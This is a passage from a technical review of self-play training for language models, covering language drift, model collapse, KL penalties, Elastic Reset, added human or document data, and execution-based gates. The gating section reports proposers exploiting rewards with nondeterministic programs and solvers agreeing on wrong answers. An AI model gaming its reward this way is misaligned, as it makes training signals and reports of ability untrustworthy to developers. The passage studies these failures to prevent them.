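Lu and colleagues report in their main text that a larger α only delayed the collapse and also lowered the German score. In an appendix, they say more cautiously that a larger α might "delay or remove" the collapse at the expense of the German. Either way, they found no α that kept both scores high. Noukhovitch and colleagues' good result for S2P does not contradict this, because their runs ended at 50,000 updates.

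To look for a cause, Lu and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses, which give the direction in which each loss rises fastest. The cosine between two gradients g₁ and g₂ is

cos = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|).

The cosine between the two losses' gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposed. A negative value means a small gradient step that reduces one loss will increase the other. The cosine stayed near zero early in training and began to turn negative when English collapsed.

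The researchers suspect a mismatch in word frequencies between the talks behind the human translations and the captions used in the game. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not show whether the conflict between gradients or the drift came first. Once agent B has adapted to a private code, a step back towards English will make its German worse, so the conflict could be a result of the drift as well as a cause. Lu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know the exact mechanism.

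Seeded iterated learning (SIL) avoided the late collapse, but the trained agent gave human translations a much lower probability than an S2P agent did, even though a language model gave the agent's own messages a high probability. Both results are possible because SIL's student learns only from the teacher's most probable wording. If the teacher always writes "a man sits on a bench", the student gives that sentence a higher probability and "a man is sitting on a bench" a lower one. The agent's English stays correct but loses much of its range, as in model collapse.

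Supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL) combines the two methods. The teacher trains on both the task and the human translations, using the S2P loss. The student then imitates the teacher's output and never trains on the task loss, so it avoids the conflict between gradients. In runs of 200,000 steps, SSIL scored about as well as the other two methods in German and had the highest English BLEU at the end. It fitted human text better than SIL but not as well as S2P. Lu and colleagues also tried adding human translations to the data that the student imitates. This was less stable, and even the best mixture was no better than SSIL.

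However, Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce SIL's benefits, despite extensive tuning and correspondence with its developers. In their experiments, SIL scored below ordinary joint training in both languages, and its English varied widely between runs. They trained agent A with REINFORCE, whereas Lu and colleagues used a technique that passes the error in the German back through the message to agent A. This difference may explain the failure, but nobody has shown that it does. SSIL therefore has support from one team in one game.

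For a proposer, S2P would mean continued training on human-written problems, which should preserve ordinary wording and the form of a properly stated problem. But the mismatch that Lu and colleagues suspect could worsen during self-play. The human problems would stay the same while the proposer was rewarded for writing harder ones each round, so the two losses might conflict most late in the curriculum.

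### Resetting the weights

Elastic Reset, Noukhovitch and colleagues' own method, lets the model drift and periodically moves it back. It keeps a running average θ_avg of the model's current weights θ and starts that average at the original weights θ₀.

1. After each training step, update the average to (1 − η) θ + η θ_avg, with η close to 1.
2. Every n steps, replace the current weights with the average.
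3. Return the average to θ₀ and continue training.

If the training algorithm uses a value function, which predicts rewards, the method does not reset it, so that the model can recover quickly. In the translation game, η was 0.99 and resets occurred every 23,000 steps. The first reset slightly lowered the German score and greatly improved the English score. The German score recovered within 5,000 steps, and the English score did not fall back to its earlier level. At the end of training, English BLEU matched that of the frozen translator, and German BLEU was only 0.3 points below the best score.

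It is less clear how much of this comes from the original weights. By the formula, they make up 37% of the average after 100 updates and about 0.004% after 1,000, so after 23,000 updates the average should consist almost entirely of recent weights. Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that averaging smooths training, so part of the benefit may come from smoothing rather than from a return to the start. In a separate test on completing film reviews in a positive tone, they reset the model directly to θ₀. This also worked, especially at high rewards, where drift was greatest.

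The method also worked on a larger model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer technical questions, using a reward learned from people's votes on a question-and-answer site. They then tested it on programming problems to check abilities that the reward did not measure.

| Training | Gain in reward | Perplexity on human answers | Programming problems solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
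| None | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| KL penalty and Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

Both models were trained with the same KL penalty coefficient, so the resets account for the difference. The perplexities are almost equal, so a researcher who looked only at perplexity could have missed the loss of programming ability.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also argue for comparing methods at equal reward. A strong penalty may appear to prevent drift when it has only slowed training. In the film-review task, larger penalty coefficients gave a better balance between reward and drift, but the model took longer to reach it.

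Resets are harder to apply to a proposer than to the agents in the translation game. Those agents returned to the same French and German captions after each reset, so their earlier progress was still relevant. A proposer reset to its original weights would write first-round questions for a solver that had already mastered them. Resetting the solver too would make the questions suitable again, but it would erase what the solver had learned, which was the purpose of the training. Resetting to an average of recent weights would lose less progress, but the average would already include any fault that had developed over several rounds.

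### Training without updating the proposer

The strictest way to keep a model close to its starting point is to freeze it. Lewis and colleagues froze one negotiator to keep its English from drifting. Several teams have also frozen a proposer, usually to test whether training it is worthwhile.

Chae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model in Absolute Zero with and without updates to the proposer role, which writes the questions. They measured entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens the model writes, which falls as its output becomes more predictable. Entropy fell in every run but stayed higher when the proposer received no updates. They suggest that ordinary self-play doubles the pressure on the model because both roles update it. Even without proposer updates, the questions could still change, because the proposer shares its weights with the solver.

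They do not report the frozen run's accuracy. In another experiment, they replaced Absolute Zero's proposer reward with R-Zero's, and accuracy fell by 2% while entropy hardly changed. The frozen run's higher entropy is therefore not evidence of a better solver, and it could simply reflect less training.

Evidence on accuracy comes from other studies. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving Absolute Zero's proposer untrained lowered the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.4 points. They call this a moderate loss and suggest that training the proposer may not yet be the most important part of the system. In R-Zero, the corresponding loss was 4.9 points.

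The broadest comparison is in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its system, PasoDoble, uses separate models as proposer and solver, so freezing the proposer keeps its behaviour from changing. The proposer reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer, and the solver earns a reward for giving the same answer. Both models first learn the required format from examples. The table shows the solver's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

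| Base model | After learning the format | Frozen proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.01 | 9.11 | 12.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.14 | 21.55 | 22.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.24 | 24.01 | 26.75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.63 | 36.05 | 38.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.19 | 32.73 | 33.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.54 | 46.84 | 51.23 |

Training the proposer instead of freezing it helped every model, by 1.1 to 4.4 points, but the frozen proposer still produced between half and nine tenths of the total improvement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the frozen proposer's questions, which stop becoming harder or more varied, so the solver soon learns all it can from them. The frozen proposer did receive a new passage of text for each question, which kept its topics varied, and R-Zero's proposer lacks this advantage.

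These comparisons may understate the value of freezing the proposer in long runs. R-Zero's trained proposer gave better results over the first few rounds, but by the tenth round the solver was far worse than before training. A frozen proposer cannot learn to write more ambiguous questions, though it will keep writing the kind it wrote at the start. Freezing also doesn't stop a solver from converging on its own wrong answers, as Shafayat and colleagues' solvers did even on fixed, human-written problems.

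### An anchor for a curriculum that has to move

Chae and colleagues took 800 prediction questions from different stages of Absolute Zero's training and had a model answer each one eight times. The later questions were harder, and the trained model wrote longer answers to them. Freezing the proposer, or using a KL penalty strong enough to prevent this change in the questions, would have removed much of the intended curriculum.

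Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play keeps a model near its starting point even without a penalty, because it can reward only what the model already writes. An output with a probability of zero would stay at zero. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so the paper extends the argument to very improbable outputs, whose probability can grow only by a limited amount in a single step. But this growth compounds. If the limit were 10% per step, 200 steps would allow growth by a factor of almost 200 million. The limit explains why new kinds of questions appear slowly, but it doesn't keep the proposer near its original distribution.

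A KL penalty limits drift, but it is poorly suited to preventing some of R-Zero's failures. When Li, Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's questions, 23.5% were invalid in the first round and 60.5% in the fifth. If the reference model writes invalid questions at the first-round rate, a proposer could reach the fifth-round rate with a divergence of only 0.31 per question. It could write only invalid questions with a divergence of 1.45. The word "punk" drew a far larger penalty each time it appeared, because the original translator almost never used it for a child. Ambiguous questions draw only a small penalty because the pretrained model already writes so many of them.

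Changing β does not solve this. Suppose invalid questions make up 23.5% of the reference model's output and a valuable new kind of hard question 0.1%. If both earn the same reward, the optimum keeps them at a ratio of 235 to 1, whatever the value of β. The same rule that favoured "child" over "punk" here favours the flawed questions. The ratio shifts towards the valid questions only if they earn a higher reward than the invalid ones.

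The curriculum can also be very sensitive to β. If a useful kind of question has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model and receives a reward of 1 while all others receive 0, its share at the optimum is about 2% with β = 0.1 and 99.8% with β = 0.05. A β that works in the first round may therefore keep the curriculum from advancing by the third. Updating the reference every round, much as DeepSeek's team did when training R1-Zero, would let the curriculum advance, but it would also let the faults grow. The rise in invalid questions between R-Zero's first and fifth rounds requires a divergence of only about 0.02 per step if spread evenly over the four steps.

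## Adding human or outside data during training

Human problems, documents and other outside material contain information that the model lacks, so they can correct faults the starting model already had, which a KL penalty cannot do. Research on model collapse has produced exact results on when such material stops the collapse. These results mostly concern models that imitate data without any reward, so they apply only partly to self-play.

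### Replacing old data or keeping it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output, with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data and the output of all earlier models.

They analysed both for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs x. The original dataset has T examples with labels y = x · w* + noise, where w* is the vector of true weights and the noise has variance σ². Every later round reuses the same inputs but relabels them with the latest fitted model's predictions plus fresh noise.

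Let e_i be the error that the noise in round i adds to the weights of a model fitted to that round alone. Under replacement, these errors simply add up:

w_n = w* + e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n.

Under accumulation, round i supplies only 1/i of the data, and the older data pull the fit back towards the previous weights. Therefore

w_n = w* + e_1 + e_2/2 + … + e_n/n.

The errors are independent, so on average their squares add. With normally distributed, unrelated inputs, the expected squared prediction error after n rounds is

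replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n,

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 10/100 = 0.1, and later errors are as follows:

| Round | Replacement | Growing dataset, latest model's output only | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
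| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |

In the middle column, each model trains on as much data as under accumulation, but all of it comes from the model before it. The error grows slowly but without limit, in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. A larger dataset therefore helps, but less than keeping the old data does.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories. The error on unseen stories rose over the rounds under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. A growing dataset of purely synthetic stories slowed the rise in error without stopping it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original stories, so "real" data here means only data from outside the loop.

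Their image experiment is less reassuring. They trained a generator on 200,000 photographs of faces, and its error rose slowly even under accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but lost details such as glasses. A loop can therefore avoid severe growth in error and still lose rare cases.

### Old data and new data

Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but in the example the error still ends 64% above the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar finding by Kazdan and colleagues, that accumulation gives a poorer final model than training on real data alone. Even one synthetic round can add substantial error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites a result by Awan and Cai that, in large samples, an estimate from synthetic data has twice the variance of one from the original data.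 The replacement formula likewise doubles the error in round 2.

A loop needs new outside data to reduce its error. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, calculated how much the bell-curve model needs. In each round, a share α of the new samples comes from the latest model and the rest from the real distribution. All samples go into one growing pool and are not labeled by source.

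If the fitted mean is off by e and a fraction α of each new batch is synthetic, the next batch is off by αe on average, which is closer to the truth by (1 − α)e. With batches of equal size, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the pool, so it multiplies the error by roughly 1 − (1 − α)/t. Over many rounds, the squared error becomes proportional to t^(−2(1 − α)), as long as more than half of each batch is synthetic. With less than half, sampling noise dominates and the error falls as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor.

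Any fixed share of fresh real data therefore brings the error to zero eventually. The share can even shrink, provided that the sum over all rounds of

(real share of the batch) × (batch size / pool size)

is infinite. With equal batches, a real share of 1/ln(t + 2) meets this condition and a share of 1/√t does not. In the second case, 10,000 batches of ten would contain about 2,000 real samples, and the number would keep growing without limit. Someone who could pick them out could estimate the mean as precisely as they liked. Mixed in with the synthetic samples, they arrive too slowly, and the error never reaches zero.

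The error can take a very long time to fall when most of the data is synthetic. If 90% of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10^15 times as much. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulation, which started from 20 real samples, the error at 90% rose by a quarter before it began to fall. With no fresh data, it rose by 74% and stayed there. Knowing which samples are real helps most when synthetic data dominate. With a million samples, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, keeping only the real ones increased the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

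Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 photographs. Every run with fresh photographs improved on its first model, and the run without them never did. However, when a high share of the training data was synthetic, the improvement stopped after some rounds, which the theory does not predict.

### Why a small synthetic share can still do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also studied linear regression, with a share p of synthetic examples in a dataset of n. When n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the error is approximately

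σ²d/n + p²c²,

where c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic labels and the true ones. More data shrink the first term but not the second. With 100 inputs and σ² and c² both equal to 1, a million real examples give an error of 0.0001. If 10% of them are synthetic, the error is 0.0101, about a hundred times as large. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that the error stops falling unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

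If 90% of the data are synthetic, this formula gives an error of at least 0.81c², while in Turgeman and Tirer's result the error can go to zero. The results differ because they assume different sources of synthetic data. In Dohmatob and colleagues' setup, the synthetic labels come from a fixed rule that is wrong, so training on more of them only makes the model learn the same mistake more precisely. In Turgeman and Tirer's setup, the synthetic samples come from the latest model, whose mistakes shrink as real data arrive.

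According to Turgeman and Tirer, *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan et al., 2025) finds that degradation grows without limit when each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, but stays bounded when it is added to the earlier data.

| Analysis | Source of the synthetic data | Real data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Each model in turn | First round only, kept | Error bounded, but above the first model's |
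| Kazdan and colleagues | Each model in turn | First round, kept | Degradation bounded |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Latest model in each round | A share of every batch | Error goes to zero if the real share does not shrink too fast |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed source with wrong labels | The rest of one dataset | Error stops falling unless the synthetic share goes to zero |

Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments support their formula to different degrees. Small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits stopped improving, as the formula predicts. In the experiments with GPT-2 and children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text only slowed improvement, though the researchers expect it would eventually stop.

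In self-play, either assumption may hold. Shafayat and colleagues took pseudo-labels from the original model, so the source of the labels was fixed. Labels from the current solver can improve as the solver learns, but only if something outside the loop corrects it.

### A few thousand human examples

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added a small number of human problems to R-Zero and called the resulting system R-Few. They drew a random 1% (about 2,300 examples) or 5% (about 11,600) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

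The proposer's prompt includes zero to five human examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on medium-difficulty questions from both the human and generated sets, and the reward gives the human questions extra weight. The human questions come with answers, but the generated ones are still labeled by majority vote.

The proposer's reward is the same as in R-Zero. Yu and colleagues also describe a term that rewards similarity to the human questions, but neither their formula nor their algorithm includes it. The human influence on the proposer therefore seems to come through its prompt and a short supervised stage that teaches it the required format.

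The table shows averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model that other researchers trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

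R-Few scored between 1.4 and 3.0 points higher than R-Zero, but the human data may not account for all of this, because R-Few also changed how the solver's questions are selected and added the supervised stage. Yu and colleagues tested the system with several parts removed, but never removed the human data alone. For the larger model, removing either the supervised stage or the selection by difficulty lowered the mathematics average from 71.0 to 69.1, and leaving the proposer untrained lowered it to 68.0. R-Zero averaged 67.6 in the same tests, so most of R-Few's advantage in mathematics disappeared when the proposer was untrained. The clearest evidence that the human data helped is the increase from 1% to 5%, which added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

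The human examples may also have kept the questions from drifting. In R-Zero, a score for the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It rose again only as the questions became extremely long, since longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. These measurements are good evidence about the form of the questions, but not about their content.

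When Yu and colleagues took the human examples from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many fields. Mathematics examples also helped in other subjects. A developer could therefore steer what the model learns by choosing the examples.

### Questions from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaced majority voting with answers from documents. A single model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question and an answer taken from the passage, while the solver sees only the question. The system uses 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half general, and none of them needs ready-made questions or labels.

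The solver answers each question eight times. If p is the share of answers that match the one from the document, the proposer's reward for a valid question is

r = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

Like R-Zero's reward, this reward is highest at p = 0.5, but it falls more gently near the peak: at p = 0.25 it is 0.82, compared with 0.5 in R-Zero before the repetition penalty. A more important difference is that p measures agreement with an answer the solver did not produce, so a solver that answered 1 to everything would receive almost no reward.

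Liu and colleagues tested four base models on eleven benchmarks. They also tried a frozen, much larger proposer, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, and gave it the same kind of documents.

| Base model | No training | R-Zero | Frozen larger proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
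| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE beat R-Zero by 2.4 to 5.4 points without using a KL penalty. In tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, removing the documents lowered SPICE's score more than replacing its reward formula with R-Zero's. Without documents, the score fell from 43.9 to 40.7. With documents and R-Zero's reward formula, it was 43.6, compared with 44.9 for the full system.

The choice of documents also affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0. Liu and colleagues report that a mixture of the two was best overall, averaging 44.9 against 43.2 for mathematical documents alone. But the eleven individual scores they list for the mathematical documents average 45.0, so the mixture made the results more balanced without raising the overall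 average.

Basing the questions on documents limited their subjects but did not stop them from getting harder. Liu and colleagues gave proposers from different stages of training the same 128 documents and had one fixed solver answer their questions. The solver's success rate fell from 55% with an early proposer to 35% with a late one. When they instead kept the proposer fixed, the success rate rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers.

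One example from SPICE shows how the questions changed and where errors could enter. From a passage about the solar system, an early proposer generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which is given in the passage. A later proposer generated a question about a fictional planet whose moon orbits at 374,000 km and causes perfect eclipses. The question asked for the planet's distance from its star. The answer, 149,600,000 km, is the passage's figure for the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The proportions in the question give about 149,700,000 km, which is close enough for a multiple-choice question. But the fictional planet isn't in the passage, so the proposer had to construct a question that the passage's number would answer. SPICE counts a question as valid if it has the right format, so a mistake in that construction could give a question a wrong label.

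R-Few and SPICE are about equally effective in Yu and colleagues' comparison. On their nine benchmarks, SPICE scored 51.4 with the smaller Qwen model and 55.4 with the larger, while R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct scored 50.7 and 56.7. Yu and colleagues copied SPICE's results from its paper but ran R-Zero themselves. Their R-Zero score for the smaller model was 48.2, compared with 46.6 from Liu and colleagues' results on the same benchmarks, so differences of a point or two between the systems mean little.

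### Whether a fixed collection runs out

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* argues that a self-play loop needs a continuing supply of outside material. Its measure of learnable structure, epiplexity, depends on the learner. Among all models P within a given size and computing budget, take the one that minimises

|P| + average of log(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the length of the model's description and X is the generated data. The first term at this minimum is the epiplexity, and the second is what still looks random to the learner. A thousand copies of one exercise have low epiplexity because a short description captures them. A thousand random digits also have low epiplexity, because there is no pattern to describe.

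In self-play, a model uses the same pretrained weights to write problems, solve them and judge the answers. Processing cannot add information to those weights in the usual statistical sense, but it can make existing information easier to learn. For example, a model proposing problems can easily multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which are much harder to find. According to the paper, self-play can progress in this way for a while, but lasting progress also requires new material from outside and either larger models or longer reasoning.

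The paper argues that a fixed collection of documents is probably not enough, because the loop would keep training on the same material. It recommends that the proposer search for new documents in response to the solver's failures. It criticises SPICE on these grounds, but also cites it as evidence that unchanging documents can keep yielding richer questions. SPICE's tests with the same 128 documents support that claim over 640 training steps, but don't show when 20,000 documents would stop yielding richer questions.

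The paper's experiments don't settle this, since they used Absolute Zero's programming tasks and no outside documents. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable structure, and induction tasks contained more of it than the other two task types. But learnable structure can be wrong. For example, a solver that always counts both ends of a range, even when the question excludes them, follows a learnable rule. The paper acknowledges that epiplexity cannot replace measures of accuracy and has not yet been widely validated.

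### What the theorems cover in self-play

The regression formulas apply most directly to answers. The inputs in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model never change, so the result cannot show whether a proposer's range of questions will narrow. The model also assumes that each round adds independent noise to the labels, but a solver's misconceptions carry over from one round to the next. If the solver consistently answers that 360 has 20 divisors, when it has 24, a pool that keeps ten rounds of its labels will contain the same mistake ten times.

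Turgeman and Tirer's theorem concerns the range of the data, but it describes a return to a fixed distribution, and a curriculum has no fixed distribution. SPICE's documents suit a curriculum better than a fixed set of target questions would, because they limit the subjects but let the difficulty rise. The theorem also assumes that nobody selects the samples. Proposer-solver systems select problems in every round, and Qiao and colleagues found that selection could remove nearly all variety even when the original data stayed in the pool.

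R-Few and SPICE both reuse a fixed collection, so they resemble a loop that keeps its original data more than one that receives fresh data. At best, the theory would guarantee only that the damage stays bounded, not that they steadily approach the truth. Unlike in Turgeman and Tirer's model, developers know which problems came from people and can give them more weight, so they can avoid the extreme slowdown that occurs when real data are lost in a mostly synthetic pool. But English in the translation game eventually collapsed despite continued training on human translations, and R-Few's 100 solver steps are too few to rule out a similar late decline.

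Outside answers protect against errors in the solver, and outside subjects protect against a loss of variety in the questions. R-Few's prompts can widen the range of generated questions, but their labels still come from a majority vote. A list of topics would have the same limitation. An answer key for a narrow set of questions would keep the solver accurate on those questions but would not make new ones more varied. SPICE's documents help with both accuracy and variety, though the answers are only as reliable as the proposer's use of the documents.

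R-Diverse uses a replay pool, which stores the system's own earlier problems for later training. Such a pool can keep old types of question in use, but it protects less against drift than human or outside data does. The accumulation theorems assume that the pool starts with real data. If it starts with a proposer's first-round questions, the same calculation only limits how far the loop can move from those questions, some of which may be invalid.

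It also matters whether the pool keeps its original answers. If the solver votes again on old questions in every round, the questions stay the same but new labels replace the old ones. This corresponds to replacement in the regression model, where the error grows with every round. Storing the original labels corresponds to accumulation, but the pool then keeps old mistakes even after the solver has learned to answer correctly. Correct answers from people, documents or executed programs avoid this problem because they don't need to change as the solver improves.

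## Checking each generated problem before training on it

Running a program can give the correct answer to a problem or show that the problem has no single answer. A data gate uses such checks to keep bad problems out of training. Earlier research on model collapse showed that filtering can make generated data useful if the filter is good enough at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How good a verifier has to be

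Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out this condition for questions with two possible labels. A generator gives the wrong label to a share p of the questions. A verifier then keeps each correctly labelled example with probability φ and each wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the examples it keeps when (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

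p < p*, where p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, a simple linear classifier trained on the selected examples becomes perfectly accurate if p is below p*, and always wrong if p is above it.

Suppose a generator mislabels 70 of 100 questions. Without a filter, p* is 0.5 and training fails. A verifier that keeps all 30 correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones leaves 30 correct and 21 wrong, so training succeeds. If it keeps half of the wrong ones, the 35 wrong labels outnumber the 30 correct ones and training fails. Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters in this theory, so a verifier that keeps 10% of the correct labels and 3% of the wrong ones would work as well as the first, given enough data.

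Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices, which a computer can check exactly. The model learned from 200,000 examples and got 20.2% of predictions right to within 1%. A new model trained on ten million of its unverified predictions did worse than the original, while training only on predictions selected by a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. When the researchers let some wrong predictions through at random, the new model still beat the original as long as p* was above about 0.65, which meant keeping roughly half of the wrong predictions. Given the original's error rate, the formula would require about 0.80. It may be too strict here because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with two labels every wrong label supports the same mistake.

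The original model could not reliably make this selection itself. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier. In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and the researchers trained new copies of it on some of them. Choosing the summaries closest to human-written ones worked best. Choosing those in which Llama-2 had the most confidence also improved on the original model, but selection by a Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries, did about as well as random selection. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked summaries that were easy to learn from. Llama-2 also processed articles that were not in its earlier training data, so the process took in outside information.

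These results concern one round of selection. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated rounds, using linear regression and a verifier with an estimate of the true weights that may be wrong. The verifier accepts an example if its label falls within a band around the value predicted by that estimate. At first, filtering removes random errors and the model improves. Over many rounds, however, the model's weights converge to the verifier's estimate, and a narrower band only changes how fast this happens. When the model's predictions lie to one side of the band's center, the verifier rejects more samples on that side, so the average of the accepted samples is closer to the center.

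A pass-or-fail check can bias what a model generates even though it gives every accepted example the same score. For example, a check that rejects programs running longer than ten seconds could push a proposer towards shorter computations. It would not bias the answers, because the interpreter computes those exactly.

### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

In the eigenvalue experiment, the matrices came from a fixed random process, but a proposer can change its problems in response to the filter and the rewards. Pu and colleagues tested a gate with a proposer that could adapt in this way, training Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver for up to 700 steps.

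In the first of two tasks, the proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The second task has the same form but uses a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. With x = 2 and y = 3, for example, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, y)) gives 6. The pretraining data contains nothing written in this language, and every expression that runs outputs exactly one whole number.

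The Python gate runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs succeed and give the same output. For the small language, the gate admits an expression only if it gives a value at all 25 points of a test grid, which excludes expressions that cause errors such as division by zero there. Without the gate, any proposal that parses enters the training pool.

The solver receives either a grounded reward, which is 1 if its answer matches the executed output, or a self-consistency reward, which is the share of its 16 sampled answers that match the one being scored. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts. Success means matching the executed output if the proposer is grounded, or the output the proposer itself supplied if it is ungrounded. An ungrounded proposer can therefore get the full reward by supplying a wrong output that the solver never produces.

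| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
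| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every gated run learned and every ungated run fell below 1%. The gated runs also got better at two related tasks, predicting a program's input and writing code, while the ungated runs collapsed on both. Gating made a far larger difference than the choice of reward. Even a solver rewarded for correct answers failed without the gate, while a gated solver with no access to the correct answers came within four points of the best run that had access.

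The small-language results are less clear-cut. Each score comes from 150 test expressions, so it has a standard error of about 0.04. The gated runs' gains of 0.07 to 0.10 are modest relative to that error, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large for the choice of test expressions to explain.

Pu and colleagues trained only one model and do not report error bars or how many seeds they used. They tested the gate with three of the four possible pairings of proposer and solver, leaving out an ungrounded proposer with a grounded solver, so their claim that the gate works with every reward they tested covers only those three.

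### Two routes to failure

Without a gate, solvers trained on self-consistency failed on both tasks because they came to agree on wrong answers. In Python, the gap between their agreement and their accuracy peaked within about 200 steps. A program that crashes has no correct output, but the solver's 16 answers can still all give the same output and receive the full reward. Bad problems can therefore yield higher rewards than good ones, where a few correct answers might prevent full agreement. Once all the answers agree, every weight in the update is zero, so the reward cannot correct the solver.

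Grounded solvers failed in a different way. Without the gate, the proposer wrote Python programs whose output changes between runs, depending on hidden random settings, how decimal numbers are displayed, or side effects. Suppose a program prints "heads" or "tails" at random. The solver can only guess, and it will match the output Python recorded from one run about half the time, so the proposer's reward stays at about 0.5 however good the solver becomes. As such programs filled the pool, the grounded reward no longer reflected how well the solver reasoned.

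This failure cannot happen in the small language, where every valid expression has one output. Ungated grounded solvers stayed near the original accuracy there, at 0.50 and 0.58. The comparison is strong evidence that ambiguous outputs caused the Python failure, and it shows that a grounded reward is reliable only if the problem has a definite answer.

The check can miss programs whose output varies. A program with two equally likely outputs will give the same output on two runs half the time, and one that prints today's date will usually pass too. Running each program more times would catch more of the random programs, but not those that print the date.

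Pu and colleagues' conclusion that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable is too strong as a general rule. Shafayat and colleagues' solvers collapsed on human-written mathematics problems with known answers, which such a gate would have admitted. On the hardest collection, the decline began only after 400 to 600 steps. Pu and colleagues' runs ended at step 700 or earlier, and their KL penalty coefficient was ten times as large as Shafayat and colleagues'. The gate clearly prevented a collapse within 200 steps, but longer runs would be needed to show that it also prevents a slower collapse.

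### Letting some invalid programs through

To test how strict the gate has to be, Pu and colleagues admitted a random share of the Python programs that failed the check. They tried seven leak rates between 0 and 100%, always with the ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency reward.

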